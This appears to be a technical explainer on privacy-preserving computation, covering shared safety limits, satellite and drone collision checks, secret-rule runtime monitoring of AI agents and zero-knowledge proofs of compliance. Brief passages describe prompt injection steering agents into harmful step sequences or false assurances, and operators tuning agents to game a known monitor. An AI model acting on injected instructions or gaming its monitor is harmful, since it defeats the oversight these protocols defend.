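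When several owners use an outside server, someone has to hold the decryption key. Two kinds of scheme handle this without letting the server see the data. In a *threshold* scheme, the owners jointly create one public key and each keeps a piece of the secret key. The strictest version requires every piece for decryption. In a *multi-key* scheme, each owner creates its own key, so new owners can join easily, but the server does more work as the number of owners grows.

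### Rounds, bandwidth and computation

| Method | Rounds of messages | Bandwidth | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing (GMW) | Grow with the depth of the circuit | Small messages for every AND gate | Light |
| Garbled circuits | A small fixed number | An encrypted table for every AND gate | Light to moderate |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | As few as one | A few large encrypted values | Heavy, especially for comparisons |

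The best method depends on the network connection as well as the rule being checked. With secret sharing, the parties must exchange messages for each layer of AND gates before starting the next. If a circuit is 30 layers deep and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, they wait 1.5 seconds in total. That delay hardly matters for an hourly power plan, but it would for two drones about to meet. Garbled circuits avoid most of the waiting but send more data. Homomorphic encryption suits owners with poor connections who can leave the calculation to a powerful server.

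This computing overhead has fallen a long way. *Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program* (2014), by the American research institute RAND, reports that the first fully homomorphic scheme made a calculation about a hundred trillion times slower. The American defence programme it assessed aimed to reduce this factor to ten million. RAND also argued that demand would be limited to parties with moderate trust in each other, because those with more trust would simply share their data and those with less would not believe the data that the others entered.

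### Cheating and collusion

The protocols above assume semi-honest parties, which follow the instructions. A malicious garbler could send a circuit that computes something else, such as whether the other company draws more than 35 megawatts. The evaluator cannot read the encrypted circuit, so it would not notice. In one defence, the garbler sends many copies of the circuit, and the evaluator demands the keys to a random selection, inspects those, and uses the rest, but this multiplies the computation and communication required.

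With secret sharing, a malicious company could alter a share during the computation. The usual defence attaches a tag, called a message authentication code, to each share. The tag depends on a secret key that no company holds in full, so a company that changes a share has to guess the matching tag to avoid detection. Modulo 1009, a guess would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so real protocols use much larger moduli.

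The circuit must also reject impossible inputs. Suppose A and B each plan to draw 60 megawatts, which already overloads the line. If C enters 989, which equals −20 modulo 1009, the total becomes 100 and the plan passes. An extra comparison can confirm that each input is between 0 and 100, but not that it is the true figure.

These defences also cannot always force a party to finish. A company may read the answer and then disconnect before the others receive it. The agents should therefore treat a missing answer as "unsafe", which protects the line but lets any company block the plan by disconnecting.

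Additive sharing resists collusion well. Even if B and C pool everything they hold, they lack A's 612, so the protocol reveals nothing more about A's draw than the answer does. But a coalition can infer more from the answer than one company can. B and C know that they draw 55 together, so they can infer from "safe" that A draws at most 45. Requiring every company's share also means that one absent company stops the computation. Other sharing schemes let a subset of the parties finish, but the same subset could then collude to read the secrets.

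Many faster protocols assume that most of the parties are honest. Two rivals cannot rely on this assumption, because each is protecting itself against the other. They must either use a protocol that works without an honest majority or bring in outsiders to help with the computation.

### Satellite collisions

Satellite operators were an early test case for these methods. Public tracking data is often imprecise and omits planned manoeuvres. Operators have better data but hesitate to share it, partly for military reasons. In *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017), each operator has four private inputs: its satellite's position, velocity and radius, and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the position is in each direction.

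The calculation combines the two uncertainties and asks how likely it is that the satellites overlap at their closest approach. In the simplified case that Lage and colleagues use, where the predicted paths meet exactly, the probability is

P = ∬ 1/(2πσₓσ_z) · exp(−½(x²/σₓ² + z²/σ_z²)) dx dz,

taken over a disc whose radius is the sum of the satellites' radii. Here σₓ and σ_z are the combined uncertainties in two directions. The integral has no exact formula, so a computer has to add up the function's values at many points. This is much harder to do on hidden numbers than adding three draws.

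Kamm and Willemson (2013) showed that satellite operators could feasibly compute collision probabilities on private data using Sharemind, a system for multiparty computation, after they built arithmetic for numbers with decimal points. In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol for two operators that doesn't require an honest majority. It combines two secure computation techniques, GMW and garbled circuits, and takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. They prove it secure against semi-honest operators, who follow the protocol but may try to learn each other's data, and show how to add authentication codes to enforce honest behaviour.

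A few minutes is fast enough to examine a close approach already identified from public data, but too slow to screen every pair of satellites. The output is a probability, which reveals more than a yes-or-no answer would.

Lage and colleagues tried fully homomorphic encryption with a threshold key. They prepared encrypted tables of the function's values in advance, so the computer only had to add, and the integral took 0.16 seconds. But the computer would first have to find the right table by comparing encrypted numbers, which they assumed it could do but did not implement. With settings that also allow multiplication and bootstrapping, the same additions took 213 seconds.

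Calculating the function under encryption was far worse. A single value took between 364 and 2,439 seconds, and the fastest run was wrong by 54%. A run of 449 seconds was accurate to within a thousandth of a percent, but even the coarsest version of the integral needs 143 values, which would take about 18 hours to calculate one after another. The scheme can process many values in parallel, at some loss of accuracy, but Lage and colleagues conclude that it does not yet meet the needs of real operations. The older circuit-based approach looks much more practical for this problem.

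*Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025) estimates the probability from random samples instead of computing the integral, using homomorphic encryption and three parties. Satellites rarely come closest at a moment when their positions are recorded, so *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (2026), a thesis at Tartu, estimates the positions in between without revealing the recorded ones. In tests on European Space Agency data, only the version that used six recorded points was precise enough for both position and velocity.

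Operators who know the probability of a collision still have to decide how to respond. In *Encrypted Collision Avoidance Maneuver via Variational Optimization*, Jang, Suh and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first method for planning an avoidance manoeuvre under encryption. The four-step method treats estimated positions and velocities as public and keeps only the covariances secret.

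1. The operators create a threshold key and send the server four encrypted numbers derived from their covariances.
2. The server makes a rough plan from public data and generates 1,024 random variations of it.
3. For each variation, the server calculates an encrypted weight, which is small if the collision risk would stay too high. It replaces the comparison this requires with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication.
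4. The server combines the variations into an encrypted weighted average, which favours safe plans that use little fuel. The operators decrypt it together.

Jang and colleagues tested this on six real close approaches from May 2026, with predicted miss distances of 77 to 243 metres. Every encrypted manoeuvre reduced the collision probability below the limit of 1 in 10,000. The manoeuvres used 24% to 63% more fuel than those a standard method planned from the same secret data without encryption. They have not yet separated how much of the extra fuel use comes from encryption and how much from their approximations.

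The test is preliminary in other ways. Operators' real covariances were unavailable, so Jang and colleagues made substitutes by rotating and shrinking the public ones. They report no running times, and their encryption settings, chosen for demonstration, still need study at standard security levels. The protocol also has a gap. The four encrypted numbers depend on the sum of both operators' covariances, but the paper does not explain how the operators compute that sum without revealing their covariances to each other.

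### Drone routes

Drones have less time and weaker computers than satellites. *Privacy-Preserving Drone Navigation Through Homomorphic Encryption for Collision Avoidance* (Luedeman, Baum and colleagues, 2024) represents each route as a chain of straight segments on a flat map and tests whether any two segments cross. In general, two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. Checking this requires multiplying the two firms' coordinates and making several comparisons.

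The first drone encrypts its route with its own key and sends it to the second. The second drone encrypts its own route with the same key, and the two jointly test whether the routes cross. The second drone learns which of its segments cross the first drone's route, but not where, and changes altitude on those segments. The first drone learns nothing about the result.

On two virtual machines about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the test took an average of 4.4 seconds and 4,634 bytes of communication for each pair of segments. An earlier method based on garbled circuits took 6.1 seconds and 39,221 bytes. The reduction in bandwidth is more useful than the reduction in time because drones may have to rely on slow long-range radio.

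Comparing two routes with ten segments each would take over seven minutes, because there are 100 pairs of segments to check. Luedeman and colleagues acknowledge that computation time currently limits use in flight.

The test also doesn't enforce the minimum-distance rule, because it only checks whether routes cross. It ignores time, so it raises an alarm even if one drone crosses a point an hour after the other. Two routes that run side by side a metre apart pass because they never cross. To enforce the rule, the protocol would have to compare distances between the drones at matching times, which requires more computation under encryption.

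Like the other basic protocols, this one assumes semi-honest drones. Luedeman and colleagues note that a drone could submit a false route made of many short, closely spaced segments to map the other drone's path, but argue that this would take too long to finish during a flight.

### Decoys and selective sharing

Agents can also hide their routes without encryption. In *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding*, Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani (2026) hide each agent among decoys. Each agent announces k pairs of start and goal positions, only one of them real. An ordinary planner finds collision-free paths for all the pairs, and each agent follows its real path and ignores the rest. From the planning messages, the other agents can narrow its position at any moment to no fewer than k places. In a stricter version, the planner also keeps different owners' agents out of each other's sensor range,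 since one sighting would show which path is real.

The real agents have less space to move in because they must avoid vehicles that do not exist. Lev Lehman and colleagues tested the stricter version with ten agents on a range of maps. The planner solved 518 problems within the time limit with k = 2, but 119 with k = 10. The average length of the solved plans, measured in steps until the last path ended, rose from 293 to 630.

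That average probably overstates how much further the real agents travel, because the last of 100 paths tends to end later than the last of 20 even if no path gets longer, and because the two averages cover different sets of solved problems. On one large map, the increase was from 944 to 1,313 steps, or 39%. Letting agents shorten their real paths afterwards, where it was safe, saved under 2% on average.

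The experiments also relied on a dispatcher that knew every agent's real start and goal and chose decoys that did not clash. Lev Lehman and colleagues describe a cryptographic alternative but warn that it can require a great deal of computation with many agents. Even perfect decoys give a weaker guarantee than a multiparty computation, because the true route is visible among the false ones. Someone who knows where a company's customers live may be able to pick it out.

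Drone traffic management uses a simpler compromise by sharing plans only with operators who need them. ASTM F3548, an industry standard published in 2021, has operators plan flights through service suppliers. Each supplier describes a flight as a set of volumes, blocks of airspace with start and end times. A shared directory records which suppliers have plans in which areas, but not the full details. When a supplier registers a new flight, the directory identifies any plans that may overlap, and the supplier requests those volumes directly from the suppliers responsible. The supplier registering the flight must then show the directory that it has the current version of each one.

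Suppliers need to exchange volumes only when their plans overlap, but they then see each other's volumes and times unencrypted. The directory also has access to roughly where and when everyone intends to fly. A volume is larger than the flight path inside it, but it may still reveal which neighbourhood a delivery is going to. A supplier could also learn more than it needs by declaring unnecessarily large volumes, and only the system's rules and oversight discourage this.

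In return, a supplier that finds a conflict can see which airspace is taken and plan around it. If a private computation returned only "unsafe", the supplier would have to guess a new route and ask again, and each answer would reveal a little more about the other flight.

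## Can behaviour be monitored when the safety rule is secret too?

The companies on the power line all knew the limit of 100 megawatts, and one comparison showed whether a plan was safe. Many rules for AI agents concern the order of actions, so checking one action at a time misses violations. For example, a payment agent may be allowed to make a second transfer only if a person has given approval since the first. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that outsiders can hide instructions in the messages and websites an agent reads to lead it through steps that each look ordinary but together do harm.

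To enforce such a rule, a monitor must follow the agent's *trace*, the record of what it does over time. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls it lightweight because it examines what a system did instead of everything it could do. Normally the monitor sees the whole trace and the agent's owner knows the rule, but cryptographic monitors can avoid both disclosures.

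### Why keep a rule secret?

A rule can reveal weak points, such as the load at which a power line fails, and it can also reveal commercial information. A buyer that limits what its agent may pay does not want sellers to know the limit. *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing companies, which spend years refining the specifications they use to find faults in customers' designs.

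An owner that knows the safety rule may also tune its agent to pass it. Koll and colleagues worry that drone operators would game a traffic authority's monitor if they knew exactly what it checked. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, cite England's National Health Service, which tied hospital funding to performance measures. Many hospitals reorganised around the measures, and at the Mid Staffordshire trust, financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Keeping the measures secret might have prevented some of this, but only until the hospitals worked them out from the funding they received.

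### Turning a rule into a machine

To enforce "no second transfer before an approval", a monitor only has to store whether the agent has made a transfer since the last approval. The monitor can be an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states with each observed action.

| Current state | After a transfer | After an approval | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Waiting | Clear | Clear |
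| Waiting | Violated | Clear | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The machine starts in Clear. If the agent makes a transfer, gets an approval and makes another transfer, the machine goes to Waiting, back to Clear and to Waiting again, which is allowed. If the order is instead transfer, transfer, approval, the machine reaches Violated at the second transfer.

A cryptographic protocol needs this machine as a circuit. Let m be 1 in Waiting and 0 in Clear, let t be 1 if the new action is a transfer, and let p be 1 if it is an approval. Then

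violation = m AND t

next m = t OR (m AND NOT p).

The monitor stops at the first violation, so it needs no extra bit for the third state.

Engineers often write safety rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool that checks conversations with a language model against temporal-logic rules.

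Listing the states becomes impractical when a rule involves counting. One of Henzinger and colleagues' test rules requires that an office building never contain fewer type A employees than type B employees. An automaton for this rule needs at least 2³² states, or over four billion, while a circuit that updates and compares the two counts needs 7,127 gates.

### Hiding the trace, then the rule

Henzinger and colleagues designed one protocol for a rule that both sides know and another for a rule that only the monitor knows. Each protocol has one system, which holds its own trace, and one monitor. After a setup phase, the system sends the monitor a single message per step, and the monitor learns only whether the trace has broken the rule. The monitor does not learn the machine's current state, because the state "Waiting" would reveal that the agent had made a transfer.

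In the open-rule protocol, the system garbles the circuit again at every step, with fresh keys, and sends it along with the keys for its latest action. The clever part is how the machine remembers its state. When the monitor evaluates the circuit, it obtains a key for the next value of m, but cannot tell whether the key stands for 0 or 1. The system then uses the same pair of keys for m in the next circuit, so the key that the monitor already holds fits. The monitor carries the state forward without being able to read it. (It gets its first key by oblivious transfer.)

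The security proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest, which makes the protocol almost unnecessary when the rule is open. A system that knows the rule and the starting state can run the machine itself and announce the result, and a system that follows instructions would announce it truthfully. Henzinger and colleagues reject such self-certification because the public would not trust it, but a system willing to lie about the result could also garble the wrong circuit.

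The hidden-rule protocol is easier to justify because the system cannot work out the result alone, but it is harder to build. Whoever garbles a circuit normally has to know how its gates are connected, and here those connections are secret. Henzinger and colleagues build every rule from a single type of gate, NAND, so only the connections need to be hidden.

1. During setup, the monitor picks a random number g for each wire that leaves a gate or carries an input. For each gate input that this wire feeds, it also picks a secret exponent t and calculates gᵗ. It sends the system the list of g's and the list of gᵗ's. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, the system cannot tell which gᵗ came from which g.
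2. At each step, the system picks one secret exponent to stand for 0 and another to stand for 1. It raises the numbers in both lists to these exponents and uses the results as keys to garble the gates.
3. When the monitor opens a gate, it finds a key gᵃ, where a is one of the system's exponents. It raises this key to the power t. Since (gᵃ)ᵗ = (gᵗ)ᵃ, the result is the key for the next gate.

Suppose the prime is 23, g is 3 and t is 2, so the monitor sends 3 and 9. If the system's exponent is 4, its keys are 3⁴ = 12 and 9⁴ = 6, modulo 23. The monitor opens the first gate, finds 12 and squares it to get 144, which is 6 modulo 23. This is the key to the second gate, and the monitor has obtained it without revealing to the system that the two gates are connected. With numbers this small, the system could detect that 9 is 3 squared, so the main tests used primes about 1,024 bits long.

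The system learns how many gates the rule has. It can also learn of a violation, because the monitor may answer each message with "proceed" or "terminate".

Small rules of 89 to 146 gates took between 0.23 and 0.30 seconds per step, but the building rule took 19 seconds. Both programs ran on one personal computer, so these times exclude network delay. Data that the rule does not use slowed the protocol only slightly, so the protocol is best suited to a small rule on a large system.

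### Rules about measurements over time

Rules for vehicles and machines often concern measurements, such as "stay above 120 metres for the next ten seconds". Koll and colleagues built a private monitor for signal temporal logic, which can express such rules. The monitor outputs a number called the robustness, which measures how far the trace was from breaking the rule and is negative if the trace broke it. If a drone reports altitudes of 150, 135 and 128 metres, its margins above 120 are 30, 15 and 8. The robustness is the smallest margin, 8, if the rule is that the drone must always be above 120 metres, and the largest, 30, if it must be above 120 metres at least once.

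One party holds the trace and the other holds the formula. Both are secret inputs to a public circuit that can evaluate any formula up to a certain depth, which is the number of levels of nested operators. The parties exchange a fixed number of messages for the whole trace instead of one per step, and both learn the robustness. Security again requires both parties to be semi-honest.

Engineers searching for faults can use the robustness to see whether a test came close to one. But it also reveals more about the secret rule than a yes or no would. An operator that guesses the form of the altitude rule can subtract the robustness, 8, from its lowest reading, 128, to find the secret limit of 120.

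Using garbled circuits, Koll and colleagues took about one second to check a trace of ten readings against a formula of depth 3. The time grew exponentially with the length of the trace, and they consider live monitoring impractical beyond about 50 readings. Some formulas also take longer to check than others, so the running time can reveal information about the formula. Running every check for the same fixed time would prevent this but would slow down the quick ones.

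Their later method is much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) replaces the garbled circuit with arithmetic on hidden numbers, which the parties can add without exchanging messages. Checking a trace of 250 readings took 1.59 seconds, or 0.13 seconds if the rule had no specific time windows. These times exclude up to nine seconds of setup and the preparation of about 4 gigabytes of random data, both of which the parties can do before they have a trace. But the method needs a complete trace, so it can report a violation only after the trace ends.

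### Splitting the monitor

*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time for live monitoring to a fraction of a second for most of its test rules by splitting the monitor across several computers. At each step, the system divides its latest output into secret shares and sends one to each computer. The computers all have the rule, which is kept secret from the system. They evaluate it together on the shares, keep the new state in shares and reveal only whether there is a violation.

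This speed requires more trust. Karimi and colleagues say in some places that one honest computer is enough and in others that a majority must be honest. Their experiments used three computers, with settings that would let any two pool their shares and read the trace, so the reported speeds depend on a majority being honest. They also depend on every computer following the protocol. A regulator that ran all three computers could read everything, so the computers need separate owners who will not collude.

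| Method | Who knows the rule | Who learns the result | Measured time | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule, Henzinger and colleagues | System and monitor | Monitor | Faster than with a hidden rule | 30 doors |
| Hidden rule, Henzinger and colleagues | Monitor | Monitor | 0.23 to 20 seconds per step, and minutes for larger rules | 30 doors or 1,000 locks |
| Garbled circuits for signals, Koll and colleagues | Owner of the formula | Both parties | About 1 second for 10 readings | 500 readings, depth 4 |
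| Arithmetic for signals, Koll and colleagues | Owner of the formula | Both parties | 0.009 to 1.59 seconds per trace, after preparation | 250 readings |
| Split monitor, Karimi and colleagues | All the monitor's computers | The computers and the system | 0.06 to 1.27 seconds per step | 1,000 doors or locks |

The doors are in the office building, and the locks are in a parallel program that must never lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row.

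*Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes an alternative that protects sensitive data by adding random noise at selected points in the monitor's calculation. It reports little loss of accuracy, but when a safety rule has a sharp limit and the true value is close to it, even a small error can change the monitor's answer.

### From one agent to several

All of these protocols check the trace of a single system. Suppose two firms' agents pay from a shared account, and the rule requires an approval between any two transfers, whichever agent makes them. If each agent makes one transfer with no approval in between, the two traces together break the rule, although neither does alone.

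The garbled-circuit protocols would need substantial changes to handle this. The system that garbles the circuit supplies the keys for its own actions, but it must not learn the other agent's actions. The other agent would therefore have to get its keys by oblivious transfer at every step, so one message per step would no longer be enough.

Secret sharing adapts more easily to several agents, because the monitor's computers can combine shares from any number of them. Karimi and colleagues tested a rule that keeps a car within a growing distance of a fixed point. For two drones, the computers could subtract one hidden position from the other and do similar arithmetic on the difference. This looks like a modest software change, but the paper defines the monitored system as a single computer and tests only that case.

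The order of events is a harder problem. Two agents may act within milliseconds of each other, and their clocks may be too far out of sync to show which acted first. The agents could work in rounds, each submitting one action or "nothing" per round, which would also hide which agents were active. The rule would then have to cover two transfers in the same round, and the safe choice is to count them as a violation. Shorter rounds would cause fewer false alarms, but a round cannot be shorter than the time the protocol needs for one step. An agent that failed to respond would also hold up the others.

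The agents must also agree on what a violation reveals. A single bit shows that they jointly broke the rule, but not whose action was responsible. To learn that, they have to include the responsible agent's identity in the output.

Researchers have studied joint monitoring without privacy. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) deals with systems with no central observation point. In *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*, Aceto, Achilleos and Anastasiadi (2024) give each trace its own monitor, and the monitors exchange observations to reach one verdict. Rival firms could not use this method as it stands, because it would reveal the observations they want to hide. No published protocol seems to check a joint rule across several agents' traces while keeping those traces private. Henzinger and colleagues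 describe the private monitoring of distributed systems as an open research challenge.

### Can an agent obey a rule it cannot see?

An agent cannot plan around a limit it does not know. In one experiment, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) ran a planner that did not know the rules, and the planner reached a state that violated them. It also seems unfair to penalise owners for breaking a rule they were not allowed to see.

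This objection matters less when the secret rule checks for something the agent already knows it should do. A hospital knows it should look after its patients without seeing the exact measure, and a testing company's customer is paying to find faults it did not anticipate. But an agent could not learn from its ordinary job that a particular power line fails at 100 megawatts.

A possible solution is for the agent to submit each action to the monitor beforehand and act only if the monitor finds no violation. Karimi and colleagues' software already has the necessary parts, although the protocol in their paper stops at the first violation. The code returns the verdict to the system at each step and, if there is a violation, keeps the machine's old state. If the payment agent proposes a second transfer too early, the machine stays in Waiting, and the agent can ask for approval and try again.

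Waiting for permission delays every action. Even a fraction of a second could matter for two drones on a collision course, though it hardly matters for a bank transfer. Approving one action at a time can also leave an agent with no permitted next step. A drone might get permission to enter a corridor and then find that the rule forbids both continuing and turning back. The rule's owner can prevent this by treating any state with no safe way out as a violation, but must work out all such states in advance.

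After a refusal, the agent also has to guess what to try next, and each answer makes it easier to tune the agent to the test. Publishing a stricter rule alongside the secret one would reduce the guessing. A grid operator could tell the companies to stay below 90 megawatts while privately checking them against the real limit of 100. Their agents could then plan normally, but some of the line's capacity would go unused.

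## What can a zero-knowledge proof show about an agent's action?

The protocols for joint computation and private monitoring mainly convince the parties that take part in them. If the three companies jointly compute the result "safe", the grid operator, which took no part, has to trust them. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that anyone can check, including a regulator a year later. Such proofs are now small and fast for a number that one agent knows. It is harder to prove that several agents' numbers together satisfy a rule, because no agent knows them all.

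### Committing to a number

The hash commitments described earlier hide a number well but make it hard to calculate with. A Pedersen commitment also allows addition. It has the form

C = vG + rH,

where v is the secret number and r is a large random number, called the blinding factor. G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together, so 3G means G + G + G. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody can feasibly work out which large number produced a given result. In particular, nobody may know which multiple of G equals H.

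Suppose company A commits to its draw of 40 megawatts. For every other possible draw, some other blinding factor would give the same C, so C reveals nothing about the draw, however much computing power a competitor has. The company also cannot later claim a different draw. To open C as 20, it would need a second blinding factor s with 40G + rH = 20G + sH. That means 20G = (s − r)H, which would reveal the forbidden relation between G and H.

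### Proving that the number is in a range

Suppose A has to prove that its draw is at most 50. The numbers in a Pedersen commitment wrap around at a huge prime q, as the shares in the earlier example did at 1009, so −10 is the same as q − 10, a number with more than 70 digits. A range proof therefore shows that the committed number is small, between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 for some agreed n.

1. The prover writes its number in binary. With seven bits, 40 is 32 + 8.
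2. It commits to each bit separately and chooses the blinding factors so that the bit commitments, multiplied by 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, add up to C. The verifier checks this sum.
3. It proves that each bit commitment contains 0 or 1.

This establishes that v is between 0 and 127. For the limit of 50, the verifier calculates

D = 50G − C = (50 − v)G − rH.

The verifier has derived D, a commitment to the cap minus v, without knowing v. The prover knows both v and r, so it can open D and make a second range proof for it. If the draw were 60, D would contain q − 10, which is too large to write in seven bits. Both range proofs are necessary. A draw of −20 would pass the second, since 50 + 20 = 70, but fail the first.

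The third step uses an older technique, the Schnorr proof. A commitment B contains 0 if it is a multiple of H, so the prover shows that it knows a number s with B = sH. It picks a random w and sends W = wH. The verifier replies with a random challenge e. The prover answers z = w + es, where w keeps z from revealing s, and the verifier checks that zH = W + eB. For example, if s is 8, w is 3 and e is 5, then z is 43 and both sides equal 43H.

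A prover who knew e in advance could cheat by choosing z first and then setting W = zH − eB. The bit proof uses this loophole. B contains 1 if B − G is a multiple of H, so the prover runs one Schnorr proof for each possible value of the bit, with two challenges that must add up to the verifier's e. It can choose one challenge in advance and fake that proof, but it can't control the other challenge, so for that proof it must know which multiple of H it is. The verifier can't tell which proof is fake.

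In practice, the prover calculates the challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, which turns the exchange into a single message. The proof still grows with every bit, but *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) compresses it so that doubling the number of bits adds only two curve points.

### A working system for single agents

Agents that need to know whether another agent's number is within a limit usually ask for the number or accept a written assurance. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, points out that an attacker who can plant instructions in an agent's input can also make it give a false assurance. The paper's Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway replaces the assurance with a range proof. Besides the agents, it has four parts:

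- A *registry* lists the predicates that agents may have to prove. The firm's governance team writes and signs them. If agents could write their own, a compromised agent could register a limit of two billion and then comply with it.
- A *prover* runs next to the data and makes the proofs.
- The *gateway* issues a fresh random number for each request and checks the resulting proof. It contains no language model.
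- An *audit log* stores each commitment and result but not the secret value. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain.

In the test case, a trading agent has to show that a client's order is worth at most $10 million. The order is worth $7.35 million, but the risk-checking agent learns only that it is allowed. The prover hashes the request's random number, the order's reference, the predicate's version and both agents' identities into the challenge, so the proof is valid only for that order.

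A 608-byte proof about a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to verify on one virtual processor core. Gopalakrishna reports these figures for a complete limit check, but they match a single range proof, and a limit check needs two. By the paper's formula, one proof covering both would take 672 bytes. The measurements for 64-bit numbers suggest it would take about 12 milliseconds to make and 2 to verify, which is still fast enough for most agents. A simple Python program that proved each bit separately took 749 milliseconds and 28 kilobytes for one range.

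Gopalakrishna also ran eleven experiments, most of them attacks. The prover could not produce a proof for a $12.5 million order. The gateway rejected altered proofs, as well as valid proofs reused for another request or another version of the predicate. The registry rejected predicates that lacked the governance team's signature. A dishonest prover failed in all 2,000 random attempts to pass off a 2 as a bit. Gopalakrishna calls this last test a check of the software and not evidence of security, which rests on the mathematics.

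The Gateway is designed mainly for agents within one organisation, which trusts its own governance team. Rival companies would first have to agree on who signs the predicates. A valid proof also applies only to the committed number, which may not be the true one.

Several range proofs can also be merged into one. For 16 statements about 64-bit numbers, the merged proof was 928 bytes instead of 10,752, and verification took 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Generating the merged proof took about 173 milliseconds. The merged proof still covers each statement separately, so sixteen orders of $10 million each would all pass even if their total exceeded the firm's limit.

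### From separate proofs to a joint limit

Proofs that each agent satisfies its own predicate establish a joint constraint only if the predicates together imply it. Three companies that each prove they draw at most 50 megawatts can still overload the power line together. Proofs that each company stays within a stricter budget do imply that the total is within the line's limit, but fixed budgets leave capacity unused.

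Pedersen commitments make it possible to check the total itself. Suppose the companies commit to 40, 35 and 20 with blinding factors of 17, 52 and 8. (Real ones are far larger.) Anyone can add the three commitments:

C₁ + C₂ + C₃ = 95G + 77H.

Subtracting this from 100G gives 5G − 77H, a commitment to the spare capacity. The companies now need only a range proof that this commitment contains a small, non-negative number. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) uses the same approach for supply chains, where a firm should not ship more of a product than it received. The range proof is needed because, as the paper notes, the result of adding commitments hides whether the difference is positive or negative.

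Each company must also prove that its own draw is not negative. Otherwise, as in the secret-sharing protocol, a company could falsely claim a negative draw and let the others exceed the limit. Bünz and colleagues describe the same danger when cryptocurrency exchanges prove they can repay their customers, since an exchange could invent accounts with negative balances to make its debts look smaller. In one such system, the range proofs that prevent this took up over 13 of the 18 gigabytes for two million customers. Bünz and colleagues calculate that a merged proof would need less than 2 kilobytes.

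Each company can make the proof about its own draw without the others' help. The proof about the spare capacity is harder, because whoever makes it has to know both the total draw, 95, and the sum of the blinding factors, 77.

One solution is for the companies to add their draws and their blinding factors by secret sharing and reveal only the two sums to an aggregator. The aggregator learns the total but no individual draw, and it cannot lie about the total because the three public commitments determine it. The grid operator would be a natural aggregator, since it can probably measure the total on the line anyway.

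If the total may be public, the companies can publish 95 and 77, and anyone can check them against the combined commitment. *Privacy-Preserving Energy Storage Sharing with Blockchain and Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2021) describes a version for shared batteries that keeps the sum of the blinding factors secret, using a Schnorr proof to show that several commitments add up to a stated total.

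If nobody may learn the total, the companies have to produce the last proof jointly. A proof of the distance rule for two drones also needs a more general method, because the rule multiplies one firm's coordinates by the other's, and Pedersen commitments can be added but not multiplied.

### Turning a rule into equations

General proof systems require a rule in the form of equations about secret numbers, with at most one multiplication of secret values in each. Cryptographers call the whole list a circuit. The rules used as examples so far all translate fairly easily:

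- *A bit.* The equation b × b = b holds only if b is 0 or 1.
- *The power line.* Seven bits for each draw and seven for 100 minus the total require 28 such equations. Additions cost almost nothing.
- *The drones.* Two multiplications give (x₁ − x₂)² and (y₁ − y₂)². More bits then show that their sum minus d² is not negative.
- *A forbidden pair.* Let a be 1 if one agent has read confidential data, and b be 1 if another has sent a message outside. The rule is a × b = 0.

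The prover then shows that it knows secret numbers satisfying every equation. A zk-SNARK is a proof of this kind that stays short and quick to verify even for a million equations, though making it takes far longer than checking the rule directly.

The translation can go wrong. If the programmer forgets the bits for one company's draw, a negative draw passes again, and the proof does not reveal the mistake. Some rules do not translate at all, such as Gopalakrishna's example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, which someone has to judge.

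*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes translating agents' safety rules in this way and using Halo2, an existing proof system, to prove compliance. In its example, an agent with a clearance level from 1 to 4 may handle only data classified at or below that level. The equations check that both levels are in range and that clearance minus classification is not negative. However, both levels are public, so the verifier could compare them without any proof.

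The evidence for Aegis comes from a simulation of up to 1,000 agents. Adapala and Alugubelly report a median proof time of 2.79 seconds, but the simulation drew proof times at random from a distribution they had adjusted to have roughly that median. None of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never changed their strategy. Adapala and Alugubelly also acknowledge in their table of threats that Aegis does not protect against collusion or unexpected group behaviour, so it would not enforce a joint constraint.

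### Producing one proof together

When several parties hold the secrets, they can run the prover's program as a multiparty computation. Each party supplies its own secrets, and the computation outputs a single ordinary proof. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, estimate that doing this naively would be millions of times slower than checking the rule directly, because proving and multiparty computation each make a calculation thousands of times slower.

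They found that some proof systems avoid most of this overhead. Much of the prover's work is multiplying public curve points by secret numbers, and each party can do this with its own share of the secret. If three parties hold 10, 25 and 5 as shares of 40, and G is a public point, they compute 10G, 25G and 5G separately, and the results add up to 40G. They exchange no messages until the end.

Over a fast connection, a joint proof took about as long as an ordinary one if most of the parties were honest, and twice as long if all but one might be malicious. Slower connections and larger groups increased the time. Very small proofs were relatively slow, because the parties spent most of the time waiting for messages.

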